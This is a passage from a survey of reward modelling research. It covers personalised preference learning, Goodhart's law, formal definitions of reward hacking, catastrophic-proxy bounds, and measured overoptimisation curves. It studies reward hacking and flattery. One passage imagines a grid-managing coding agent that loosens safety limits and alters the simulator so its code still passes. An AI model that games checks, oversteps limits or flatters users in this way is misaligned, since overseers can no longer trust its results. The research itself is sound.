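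Real preference data that identifies each user is scarce, so Singh and colleagues generated more than a million artificial preferences. For general questions, they wrote 1,500 personas and had a language model choose answers on each persona's behalf. When a persona's description didn't determine the choice, the model picked an answer at random and added a detail to the description that would explain it. Without that detail, a persona with no stated diet might have preferred vegan recipes in one comparison and steakhouses in the next.

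With simulated users, the personalised answers beat the original model's 82.6% of the time, or 90.3% if the model wrote a description first. Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 real people, who each judged answers to 11 questions. These participants preferred the personalised answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model trained to imitate varied answers 72.3% of the time.

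This is good evidence that training on simulated users can help real ones, but weaker evidence that personalisation itself helps. Singh and colleagues built their method on IPO, a close relative of direct preference optimisation, and IPO on its own already beat the original model 72.4% of the time with simulated users. Real people may therefore have liked the personalised model partly because of preference training in general. Comparing it with a model that had the same training but was not given users' earlier choices would separate the two effects.

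### Two-level learning with one set of preferences

Developers can also use inner and outer updates for purposes other than telling people apart. As RLHF changes a policy, its answers become less like those that people compared, and the reward model gives them more similar scores. *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues) describes MetaRM, a method for spreading the scores out again without new labels. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt, and a trial update to the reward model pushes their scores apart. MetaRM then calculates, from this trial position, the change that would best fit the original human comparisons, and applies it to the reward model as it was before the trial. This favours changes that both fit the human comparisons and separate the new answers' scores.

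Dou and colleagues alternated between updating the reward model and training the policy. Human judges preferred the policy's summaries to the starting model's 54% of the time after the first round and 77% after the fourth, but only 69% after the fifth. In two tests on dialogue, the win rate peaked in the third round. One possible reason for the decline is that the trial update widens the gaps between scores even when the worse answer scores higher. The researchers found that the reward model stayed about as accurate on held-out comparisons from the original data, but they did not report how accurately it ranked the new policy's answers.

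*Meta-Reward-Net*, by Liu, Bai and colleagues, evaluates a learned reward by what a robot learns from it. Like many reinforcement learning systems, it estimates the total reward that will follow from each possible action. The inner step updates these estimates using the current learned reward. The outer step uses the estimates to predict which of two clips a person preferred, and adjusts the reward so that estimates learned from it predict these preferences better. The method also fits the reward to the comparisons in the usual way.

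With 100 comparisons, this method learned tasks such as opening a window better than earlier methods did. When Liu and colleagues studied two tasks with up to 2,000 comparisons, the advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew. A program supplied all the labels without errors. Labelling errors could do more harm here than in ordinary reward modelling, because the same comparisons shape both the reward and the test of whether the reward is working.

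Alfano and colleagues apply the idea to the training formula itself. They used evolutionary search to vary a family of formulas and keep those that worked best on simulated robot tasks. Some beat existing formulas on noisy or mixed-quality data, and the results helped them design a better formula for training a language model. Such a search needs a way to score each candidate formula. In a simulated robot task, the known true reward can provide the score, but there is no known true reward for real users.

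### People unlike those in training

A weighted sum can represent a new person only if their taste is some combination of the base functions. Cai and colleagues use just two, so people's rankings can differ only in how they weight the two. They found that adding more functions gave no noticeable gain. This may mean that the people in their datasets differ in few ways, or that a handful of comparisons is too few to reveal other differences.

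Even after adaptation, their system correctly predicted only 37.9% of choices for the worst-served tenth of new users on PRISM, which is worse than guessing. Giving extra weight to hard-to-fit users raised this figure by only 0.7 points. Some of the shortfall may be due to chance, because each person had only about three conversations left for testing. If the system's true accuracy were 65% for every user and each user had ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37% by chance. Testing the same people again on new comparisons would show how many of them the system consistently predicts poorly.

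Artificial users can hide this problem. Singh and colleagues checked how much their personas disagreed and generated new data when they disagreed too much, because meta-learning needs users to have something in common. This probably makes training easier, but it leaves out the people for whom personalisation would matter most.

A starting point learned from earlier tasks can be a handicap. Hejna and Sadigh expect that training a reward model from scratch would work better for a task very different from the earlier ones. They saw a mild case of this when people taught the robot to close a door. It could have slammed its arm into the door, but its earlier training biased it towards grasping the handle first. People's preferences also change, but Cai and colleagues assume that they stay the same while the system adapts to a user.

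### Does fitting each person reward flattery?

A personal reward model learns whatever one person's choices have in common, including a liking for agreement. Suppose Ben always picks the answer that supports his opinion. In a pooled reward model, people who would rather hear when they are wrong partly offset his choices, but a personal model is trained only on his. If the answers that agreed with him were also the clearest, a few comparisons can't show whether he values clarity or agreement, and a policy can raise its score by supplying either. Cai and colleagues warn that personalised rewards may be easier to exploit because they rest on so little feedback.

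Barreto and colleagues warn that personalisation could encourage flattery and create echo chambers, in which people hear only their own views. Singh and colleagues raise a similar concern, and they limited their questions to harmless subjects such as travel. None of the three groups measured whether personalised models flatter people more, so the severity of the effect is unknown.

Barreto and colleagues think that the language model can be a safeguard. If it writes only truthful answers and the personal reward just selects one of them, Ben's taste can affect the style but not the facts. But drawing more candidate answers makes it more likely that one of them is false and flattering. Developers could also personalise only part of the reward, adding a score for factual accuracy with a weight that is the same for everyone, so that no user's choices can reduce it. Cai and colleagues similarly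 suggest combining personal rewards with a shared safety model. Someone would still have to decide what counts as personal taste.

### Learning how to interpret feedback

All these methods use a fixed rule, usually the Bradley–Terry formula, to infer what people want from their choices. Meta-learning can't correct that rule, because the query set it uses for checking contains more choices of the same kind. If confident answers impress most people, the learned starting point will include a preference for confidence, and each new user's query set will seem to confirm it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that people's goals can't be separated from their mistakes using behaviour alone, and this holds however many users are observed.

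Some researchers therefore want systems to learn the rule of interpretation as well. Stuart Armstrong's *Research Agenda v0.9* (2019) proposes building a person's values from the partial preferences they already have, such as which of two imagined situations they would rather be in. These preferences often conflict. Armstrong would resolve the conflicts using the person's *meta-preferences*, their views about which of their preferences should count. If someone keeps clicking on alarming headlines but wishes they didn't, that wish is evidence that the clicks should count for less. Where a person has no such views, the method uses default rules that its designers choose.

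In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Abram Demski starts from the observation that any feedback may be wrong. He compares this to language learning, in which children learn to speak correctly from adults who make mistakes, and later use what they have learned to recognise those mistakes. Demski wants a machine to be able to reinterpret old feedback in the same way. People could tell it that an answer was bad, that their earlier praise had been a mistake, or that it was drawing the wrong kind of conclusion from praise.

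The main objection is that learning to interpret feedback also requires a loss. Developers would have to score interpretations, for example by whether people endorse them, and people can endorse a flattering account of their own motives. A third level to judge those scores would need its own loss, and so on. Demski accepts that no level has a perfect loss. He proposes letting the system learn at every level at once and carry lessons between levels, so that every assumption stays open to correction. This is an advantage over a fixed rule, which will repeat its mistakes on new feedback. But the system still has to start with some way of deciding which corrections to accept, and if that is badly wrong, it may reject the feedback that would have fixed it. Demski offered this as a research agenda and left open how to build such a system.

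## Why does optimising a good proxy make it a worse one?

A reward model can score a policy's usual answers almost as people would and still make the policy worse. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, illustrates this with a policy that has only three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Starting probability | True value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
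| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy reward gives 60% weight to true value and 40% to an irrelevant feature that raters happened to like. Suppose this feature is a confident tone, and answer C is wrong but stated very confidently. At the start, the policy rarely gives answer C, so the proxy has a high correlation with true value, 0.88.

The best policy under a KL penalty weights each starting probability by exp(*r*/β). We can call 1/β the *optimisation pressure*, because a smaller penalty lets the policy move further. With these numbers, the formula gives:

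| Pressure | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 30 | 91.8% | 1.4% | 6.8% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 200 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 |

At first, probability moves mostly from B to A, which improves both averages. Once B has almost disappeared, the proxy reward can rise further only by moving probability from A to C. True value peaks at a pressure of about 29, drops below its starting level at about 121, and approaches 0.4 as the pressure grows without limit.

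The same calculation works for any number of answers. When the pressure rises slightly, each answer's probability changes in proportion to π(*y*) · [*r*(*y*) − average *r*]. Adding up the effects gives

change in average proxy reward = variance of *r*,
change in average true value = covariance of *r* and *u*,

per unit of pressure, with both quantities measured under the current policy. A variance is never negative, so the proxy reward never falls. True value rises only while the proxy and the true objective are positively correlated among the answers the policy gives now. Optimisation changes those answers, so a high correlation at the start doesn't show how long the improvement will last.

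### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart described this pattern in 1975 when writing about monetary policy. The usual wording of Goodhart's law comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways it happens.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals true value plus random error, so picking the highest-scoring answers favours those whose errors happened to raise their scores. If true value and error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, an answer that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better than the average answer. The proxy overstates the gain, but a higher score still means a better answer on average, so this variant alone doesn't make the chosen answers worse.

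In *extremal* Goodhart, the relationship between proxy and true value no longer holds at unusually high scores, as with answer C. If the policy gave all three answers equally often, the correlation would be exactly zero instead of 0.88. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same process in language models, where strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data.

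*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the true value are correlated but raising the proxy doesn't raise the true value. Good answers may tend to be long because they explain more, but padding a bad answer doesn't improve it. In *adversarial* Goodhart, somebody with other aims exploits the measure. For example, if a chatbot's developers reward it for citing sources, a company can fill the web with pages designed for it to cite. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) praises the four-way division for distinguishing harmless drift from optimisation that searches for the gap between proxy and goal.

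### Proxies that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied proxies that omit something people value. They describe the world as a list of features, each with a lowest possible level. Features require resources, which are limited. The true objective depends on every feature, but the proxy depends on only some of them, and increasing any of those always raises the proxy's score.

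They proved that if optimisation settles on a state with the highest possible proxy score, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest level. Neth repeats the proof in *Against Proxy Optimization*. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, reducing it a little would free some resources without changing the proxy score. Using those resources to increase an included feature would raise the score, so the original score could not have been the highest possible.

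Neth gives an example with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True value is *x* + *y*, neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit the world to 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone leads to 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This lowers true value from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the world started with 2 of each.

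Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore needed another condition to show that the proxy does harm. They assumed that nobody can keep trading one feature for another indefinitely without running out of resources or falling below any given level of true value. Under this assumption, they proved that optimisation can push true value below any level if some omitted feature can fall low enough.

Neth, a philosopher, thinks this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it holds in the example that starts with 2 of each, where optimising the proxy helps. The theorem shows what would happen if features could fall far enough, but a floor may prevent this. The condition is too strong because it excludes every true objective with a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can fail under those objectives too.

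Neth suggests a replacement condition called *Actual Balance*. It requires that some feature the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current state. Under this condition, fully maximising the proxy always leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The condition holds when the world starts with 3 of each feature and fails when it starts with 2 of each. Neth's criticism corrects the argument for proxy failure but leaves its conclusion largely intact. However, Actual Balance assumes that nothing can make up for losing the omitted feature, so anyone applying the result to a real proxy has to establish this separately.

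### How rare are safe proxies?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if one policy can have a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although cleaning those two is worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all. Any plan with a higher proxy score then cleans at least one more of the counted rooms, which makes up for the 1 lost if the kitchen is left dirty.

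Even this proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic 60% of the time and cleans nothing else. Its expected proxy and true rewards are both 0.6. If it instead cleans the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen every time, its expected proxy reward falls to 0.5 while its expected true reward rises to 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when all random policies are available, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, so each reward function is a direction in the space of these frequencies. If two directions differ, some change in the frequencies increases one reward and decreases the other, and random policies leave enough room to make that change. Considering only policies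 that already score well on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

A language model is a random policy of this kind. To be unhackable, a useful reward model would have to equal the true objective multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant for each prompt. No model fitted to a limited number of comparisons will match it that exactly. However, Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, since hackability means only that a harmful change exists, and training may never make it. They also proved that for any finite set of policies, some nontrivial pair of reward functions is unhackable. Training passes through a finite number of policies, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

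Jacek Karwowski and colleagues used the same geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) to work out when to stop optimising a proxy. A policy can move straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a limit, such as B's probability falling to zero in the three-answer example. Then it has to turn. If developers know that the directions of the proxy and the true objective are at most θ degrees apart, any step within 90 − θ degrees of the proxy's direction can't lower the true objective. They should stop when training leaves this range.

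This rule prevents a decline but can also prevent a lot of improvement. In the three-answer example, the two directions are 90 degrees apart, so the rule would forbid even the early gains. Those gains occur because the KL-penalised policy changes each probability in proportion to its size, so the probability of the rare answer C grows slowly at first. Developers also need to know θ, which depends on the true objective they can't measure.

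### Correlation and average error

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan give a less demanding definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They consider only proxies that are positively correlated with the true reward under a starting policy, and they define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and earning less true reward than the starting policy did. In the three-answer example, the policy at a pressure of 100 earns less true reward than the best policy but no less than the starting policy, so it isn't reward hacking. By a pressure of 200, true reward has fallen below the starting policy's, which counts as reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves, under its own assumptions, that its repaired rewards are not hackable.

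A short calculation shows how much protection a correlation gives. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the starting policy, and let ρ be the correlation. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an unrelated part. How far a new policy can raise the average of the unrelated part depends on

χ² = average of [π(*y*)/π₀(*y*) − 1]² over answers *y* from the starting policy.

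By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), the increase is at most the square root of χ². Therefore

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)] / ρ.

In the three-answer example, this bound guarantees a true value of at least 0.831 at a pressure of 30, 0.782 at 100 and 0.542 at 200. The actual values are only slightly higher, at 0.862, 0.784 and 0.555. For long texts the guarantee soon becomes useless, because χ² is at least exp(KL) − 1. At a KL divergence of 10, even a correlation of 0.88 allows an error of 71 standard deviations.

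Laidlaw and colleagues found that a KL penalty on a policy's actions can be ineffective. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) summarises their remedy, which is to limit changes in how often the policy reaches each situation instead. This matters for agents because a small change in an agent's actions can lead to situations that the starting policy never reached.

Like a high correlation, a low average error on the training data does not guarantee a good policy. According to Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), a reward model can have a low average error and still lead to a policy with high *regret*. They measure regret as the shortfall from the best policy, divided by the gap between the best and worst policies.

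Suppose a reward model scores answers A and B perfectly but gives C, the worst answer, the highest score: 1.0 instead of 0.4. If C makes up 2% of the data, the average error is only 0.012. But a policy that maximises this reward always answers C, so its regret is 100%. If C made up one answer in a million, the average error would be 0.0000006 and the regret would be the same. A low average error rules out this failure only if it is small compared with the probability of the rarest answer the policy could learn to give. Language models can write an enormous number of improbable texts, so ordinary accuracy tests can't rule it out for them.

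### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty should discourage a policy from making rare answers common. Kwa and colleagues showed that whether it does depends on the distribution of the proxy's error, which is the proxy reward minus the true value. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a level *t* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. Wealth is an example. If two randomly chosen people together own a billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it.

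They proved that if the starting policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an average proxy reward as high as you like with a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. To construct it, take all the answers that score above *t* and raise their total probability to 1/*t*. This adds at least about 1 to the average reward. The divergence is roughly

(1/*t*) · log[(1/*t*) / (starting probability of exceeding *t*)].

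If the starting probability is 1/*t*², the divergence is about 0.006 at *t* = 1,000 and falls towards zero as *t* grows. If the starting probability is exp(−*t*), which isn't heavy-tailed, the divergence is about 0.99 at *t* = 1,000 and never gets close to zero.

Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time but occasionally gives an answer with an extremely high proxy reward. If true value isn't heavy-tailed, the policy is on average hardly better than the starting one, however high its proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. "Catastrophic" here means that all the benefit of optimisation is lost, and the policy need not do any damage.

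They also proved that the true value of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty shrinks, provided that true value and error are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, true value has no upper limit, and the proxy's distribution is continuous. Under these conditions, high scores come partly from quality, as in regressional Goodhart.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two small reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for random strings of words were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for texts that this model would give extreme scores. Giving the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13. The policies that worry them were therefore unavailable with this reward model, although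 newer models and other sources of reward could have heavier tails.

The positive result offers limited reassurance because it assumes independence, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge appears not to hold in practice. In the three-answer example, no reward is extreme, but true value still falls because the answer with the most irrelevant appeal is also the worst one. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

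### Capable agents and fixed objectives

Most known cases of reward hacking do little harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) argues that this will change as systems become more capable. The paper is about *consequentialist* objectives, which score the outcome regardless of how it came about. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. The alternative is to score the actions themselves, as when a model learns to imitate people.

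In their model, the designer fixes a proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They define catastrophe using two reference points:

- *Contemporary value* is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's goals. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, useless but harmless.
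- *Primordial value* is the best expected result of a highly capable agent that maximises a reward function chosen without any such information. This agent might rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose.

They expect primordial value to be close to zero and much lower than contemporary value. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *T* between the two. Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's goals that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

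information ≥ (1/*p*) · D(*T* ‖ ε).

Here *p* is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. ε is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability *T* and one with probability ε. The theorem assumes that the values of outcomes are independent of one another and unrelated to what the agent can achieve.

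In the simplest case, the outcomes fall at random into many groups, and the agent can reach only one group. It discovers which one after the designer has fixed the proxy, and picks the highest-scoring outcome in that group. The highest-scoring outcome therefore has to be good in most of the groups. Information about one group doesn't help with another, so the designer has to provide it for each group separately. The less likely a given outcome is to be attainable, the more groups there are.

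The size of the bound depends heavily on its inputs. With *T* = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If an agent could reach any given outcome in only one environment in a billion, the designer would need 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, a manageable amount. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome, such as the complete record of a coding agent's future work, might take terabytes to specify, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes. But D measures the information needed to find any good outcome, not to describe a particular one in full. For D to reach a terabyte, ε would have to start with trillions of zeros after the decimal point.

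The assumption that outcomes have independent values is also doubtful, because people's values have structure. An instruction like "keep the power on" rules out many bad outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues extended the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value, where *p* is the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that *p* stays tiny if similar outcomes are equally hard to reach. This is plausible for small groups. But a capable agent could reach a broad group in almost any environment, so the bound would be only a few bits.

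The best argument for this view is that the outcomes in a broad category, such as power cuts, are rarely all equally good or bad. Its example is an imagined coding agent that manages an electricity grid. The agent's proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes safety simulations. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The power stays on, but the risk of a disastrous blackout rises. The designer could forbid this trick once somebody had thought of it, but listing all such tricks in advance is difficult.

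The same authors proved a more hopeful result, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*. For any limit on information above zero, some proxy within that limit improves on contemporary value if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to an uninformed policy. They build this proxy by adding independent noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward. As optimisation pressure increases from zero, the true value initially rises at a rate proportional to how much it varies among the uninformed policies, so a small enough amount of pressure helps.

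This is the covariance rule from the three-answer example in a more general setting. A suitable proxy is useful under some limit on capability, but the gain may be small, and some proxies have no such limit. If a proxy is negatively correlated with true value from the start, optimising it reduces true value immediately.

### What counts as a catastrophe?

The March definition is partly circular. Primordial value is low only if a capable agent with an arbitrary goal would do great damage, which depends on the environment. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy later called an early definition of this kind "problematic" for that reason and proposed another in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026).

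Their new reference points don't involve an agent with an arbitrary goal. *Baseline value* is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. *Orthogonal value* is the value of a course of events that is independent of the designer's preferences and has the shortest possible description as a computer program. Performance *V* is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

*V* ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value).

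They illustrate this with Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Suppose somebody has spent years building a city. A very short program can fill every cell of the world with a random block, or with air. Either would destroy the city, which most players would call a catastrophe. But neither would produce what this player hates most, a city of buildings shaped like giant spiders. Orthogonal value is therefore far below baseline value and far above the worst possible result. This matches the usual worry that an AI system will destroy what people value as a side effect.

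The definition also provides a scale of severity, which definitions of reward hacking lack. In Marklund and colleagues' simple grid world, baseline value is about 7.8 and orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5. A robot that knocks over a vase performs only slightly below the baseline.

One weakness is that *V* averages over everything the designer is uncertain about. If an agent has a 95% chance of achieving 10 in the grid world and a 5% chance of achieving 0, its average is 9.5. That is above the baseline, so by this definition its performance isn't catastrophic to any degree. Many people would still refuse to deploy a system with a 5% chance of destroying everything they had built. The definition also depends on the programming language, although Marklund and colleagues expect all common languages to give similar results. The March bound contains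 the primordial value, so the bound doesn't automatically apply to catastrophe in the new sense.

### Which assumptions hold for language models?

Some of the assumptions fit language models well. Kwa and colleagues point out that a model writes a text by simply adding each new word to the previous ones, and that the reward depends only on the finished text. The assumptions fit agents that use tools less well, because the same command can have different results at different times.

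Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model fits less directly. A reward model takes the whole answer as input, so it doesn't have to ignore any feature of the text. But it has no access to facts outside the text, such as whether a cited source exists or what will happen to somebody who follows the advice. A policy also may not have to give up accuracy to sound more confident. The theorem applies only where the two compete for something limited, such as the length of the answer or the effort that goes into it.

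Full optimisation is the assumption that fits current practice worst. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem and the March bound both describe a policy that gets the highest possible proxy reward. Developers usually limit each training step, often penalise divergence, and stop long before that maximum. Results about partial optimisation, such as the covariance rule and early stopping, are therefore more relevant to current training. Most deployed models have fixed weights and are no longer being trained towards a reward. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave open whether such models might behave as if they were still pursuing an objective.

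Developers can also update the proxy by collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under their conditions, optimisation reaches the true optimum if the proxy keeps switching to the features that currently matter most and least, while all the others stay constant. Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and its effect on true value, and people use proxies because they can't do that. A more modest strategy is to optimise until things get worse, then stop and improve the proxy. This only requires knowing whether true value is rising or falling, but that can still be hard to tell when harm appears late or has several possible causes.

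None of these theorems predicts how far developers can train a particular language model before the true value of its answers starts to fall. That depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed over the answers the language model learns to give, which researchers have to find out by experiment.

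## How much optimisation can a learned reward bear?

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far a policy could be optimised against a learned reward before human raters stopped seeing improvement. They trained several policies, each with a different KL penalty, against an early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters. Labellers compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with the human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the reward model kept predicting improvement, but the labellers liked the summaries less and less. Eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

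One of these policies reached a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the two policies the researchers finally chose. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Most of its published summaries use the same odd phrases and end with pleas for help, but they still convey roughly what the post was about. The pleas may exploit a specific flaw in the reward model. Another reward model of the same size was tested on embarrassing stories whose writers weren't asking for advice. About two thirds of the time, it scored a summary higher with "What should I do?" added to the end.

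The learned reward still withstood more optimisation than ROUGE, the word-overlap measure. When the researchers used each measure to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE.

The reward model's accuracy also fell as the policy improved. A larger version agreed with labellers on 70% of comparisons between an imitation model's summaries, but on only 62% of those between summaries from a policy trained on feedback. The second set of comparisons was probably harder, because the labellers' agreement with one another fell too, from 71% to 60%. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the policy was exploiting the reward model's errors.

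### Replacing people with a gold reward

Tracing the whole curve with human raters would take an enormous number of judgements, because the differences are small and each point needs its own measurement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true objective, or "gold reward". It compared pairs of answers and always chose the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these choices, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. Since the gold reward could score any answer, they could measure the true objective at every stage.

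One example uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a small proxy. Of 10 answers, the highest-scoring by the proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge's. Scores on single questions are erratic like this, but the averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

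Gao and colleagues describe these curves using *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. If the starting policy's average gold score is set to zero, the gains are

best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d* · (*a* − *b* · *d*),
reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d* · (*a* − *b* · log *d*).

The numbers *a* and *b* are positive and differ between the two methods. *a* describes how fast the gold score would rise without overoptimisation, and *b* describes how strongly overoptimisation counteracts that rise. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives the researchers tried fitted worse.

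To find the peak for best-of-*n*, set the slope of the curve to zero:

*a* − 2*b* · *d* = 0, so *d* = *a*/(2*b*).

Substituting this into the formula gives a peak height of *a*²/(4*b*). The gain returns to zero at *d* = *a*/*b*, which is twice the value of *d* at the peak and so four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the same method puts the peak at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1), with a height of *b* · *d*, and the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

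Suppose, for illustration, that *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2. The formula for best-of-*n* then gives:

| Answers drawn | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 |

Most of the benefit comes early, and the curve is nearly flat around its peak. Drawing 1,400 answers instead of 64 adds only 0.10, and going on to 60,000 loses about as much. Losing the entire gain would take around 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can overshoot the peak more easily because it doesn't need exponentially more answers to move further from the original model.

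Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-*n* after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. They could not find a formula that predicted the proxy score as reliably.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies could be optimised further before the gold score began to drop. In reinforcement learning, *a* was nearly the same for every proxy, while *b* fell steadily as the proxies grew, so with a larger proxy the gold score peaked higher and at a greater divergence. Policy size mattered much less, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score and gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

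The amount of data also mattered, but they found no simple formula for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, while training once on 8,000 different ones did.

The KL divergence at the peak for one method can't be used to predict the peak for another. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-*n* did for the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither score. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that human raters judged the two methods' summaries about equally good at the same average reward.

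A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. It made the policy converge sooner, much as early stopping would, and widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, and they left the penalty out of their other experiments. If the result holds generally, a KL penalty can limit how far the policy moves from its starting point but doesn't improve the gold score it reaches at that distance.

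Suppose developers split a total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds and refit the reward model to new comparisons before each one. If *a* and *b* stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the total gain is

*k* · (*d*/*k*) · [*a* − *b* · log(*d*/*k*)] = *d* · (*a* − *b* · log *d*) + *b* · *d* · log *k*.

The last term is the benefit of the extra rounds. It grows with the logarithm of *k*, so going from 4 rounds to 16 only doubles it. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula without testing it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

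If people approve of a bad answer because it looks good, a gold reward trained on their choices will also score it highly, and the experiment will count this as a success. The proxies and the gold reward were also all built on GPT-3 models, so they may have shared mistakes that people wouldn't make. Both problems could make a learned reward look safer than it is. Stiennon and colleagues also found a peak with real people, so its existence is well supported, but the measured values of *a* and *b* are specific to this set-up.

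### The same pattern without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) got slightly worse late in training, which raised the question of whether overoptimisation can happen without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) investigated this with DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss formulas. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the KL penalty. In place of the gold reward, they used GPT-4's preferences between the models' summaries and human-written ones.

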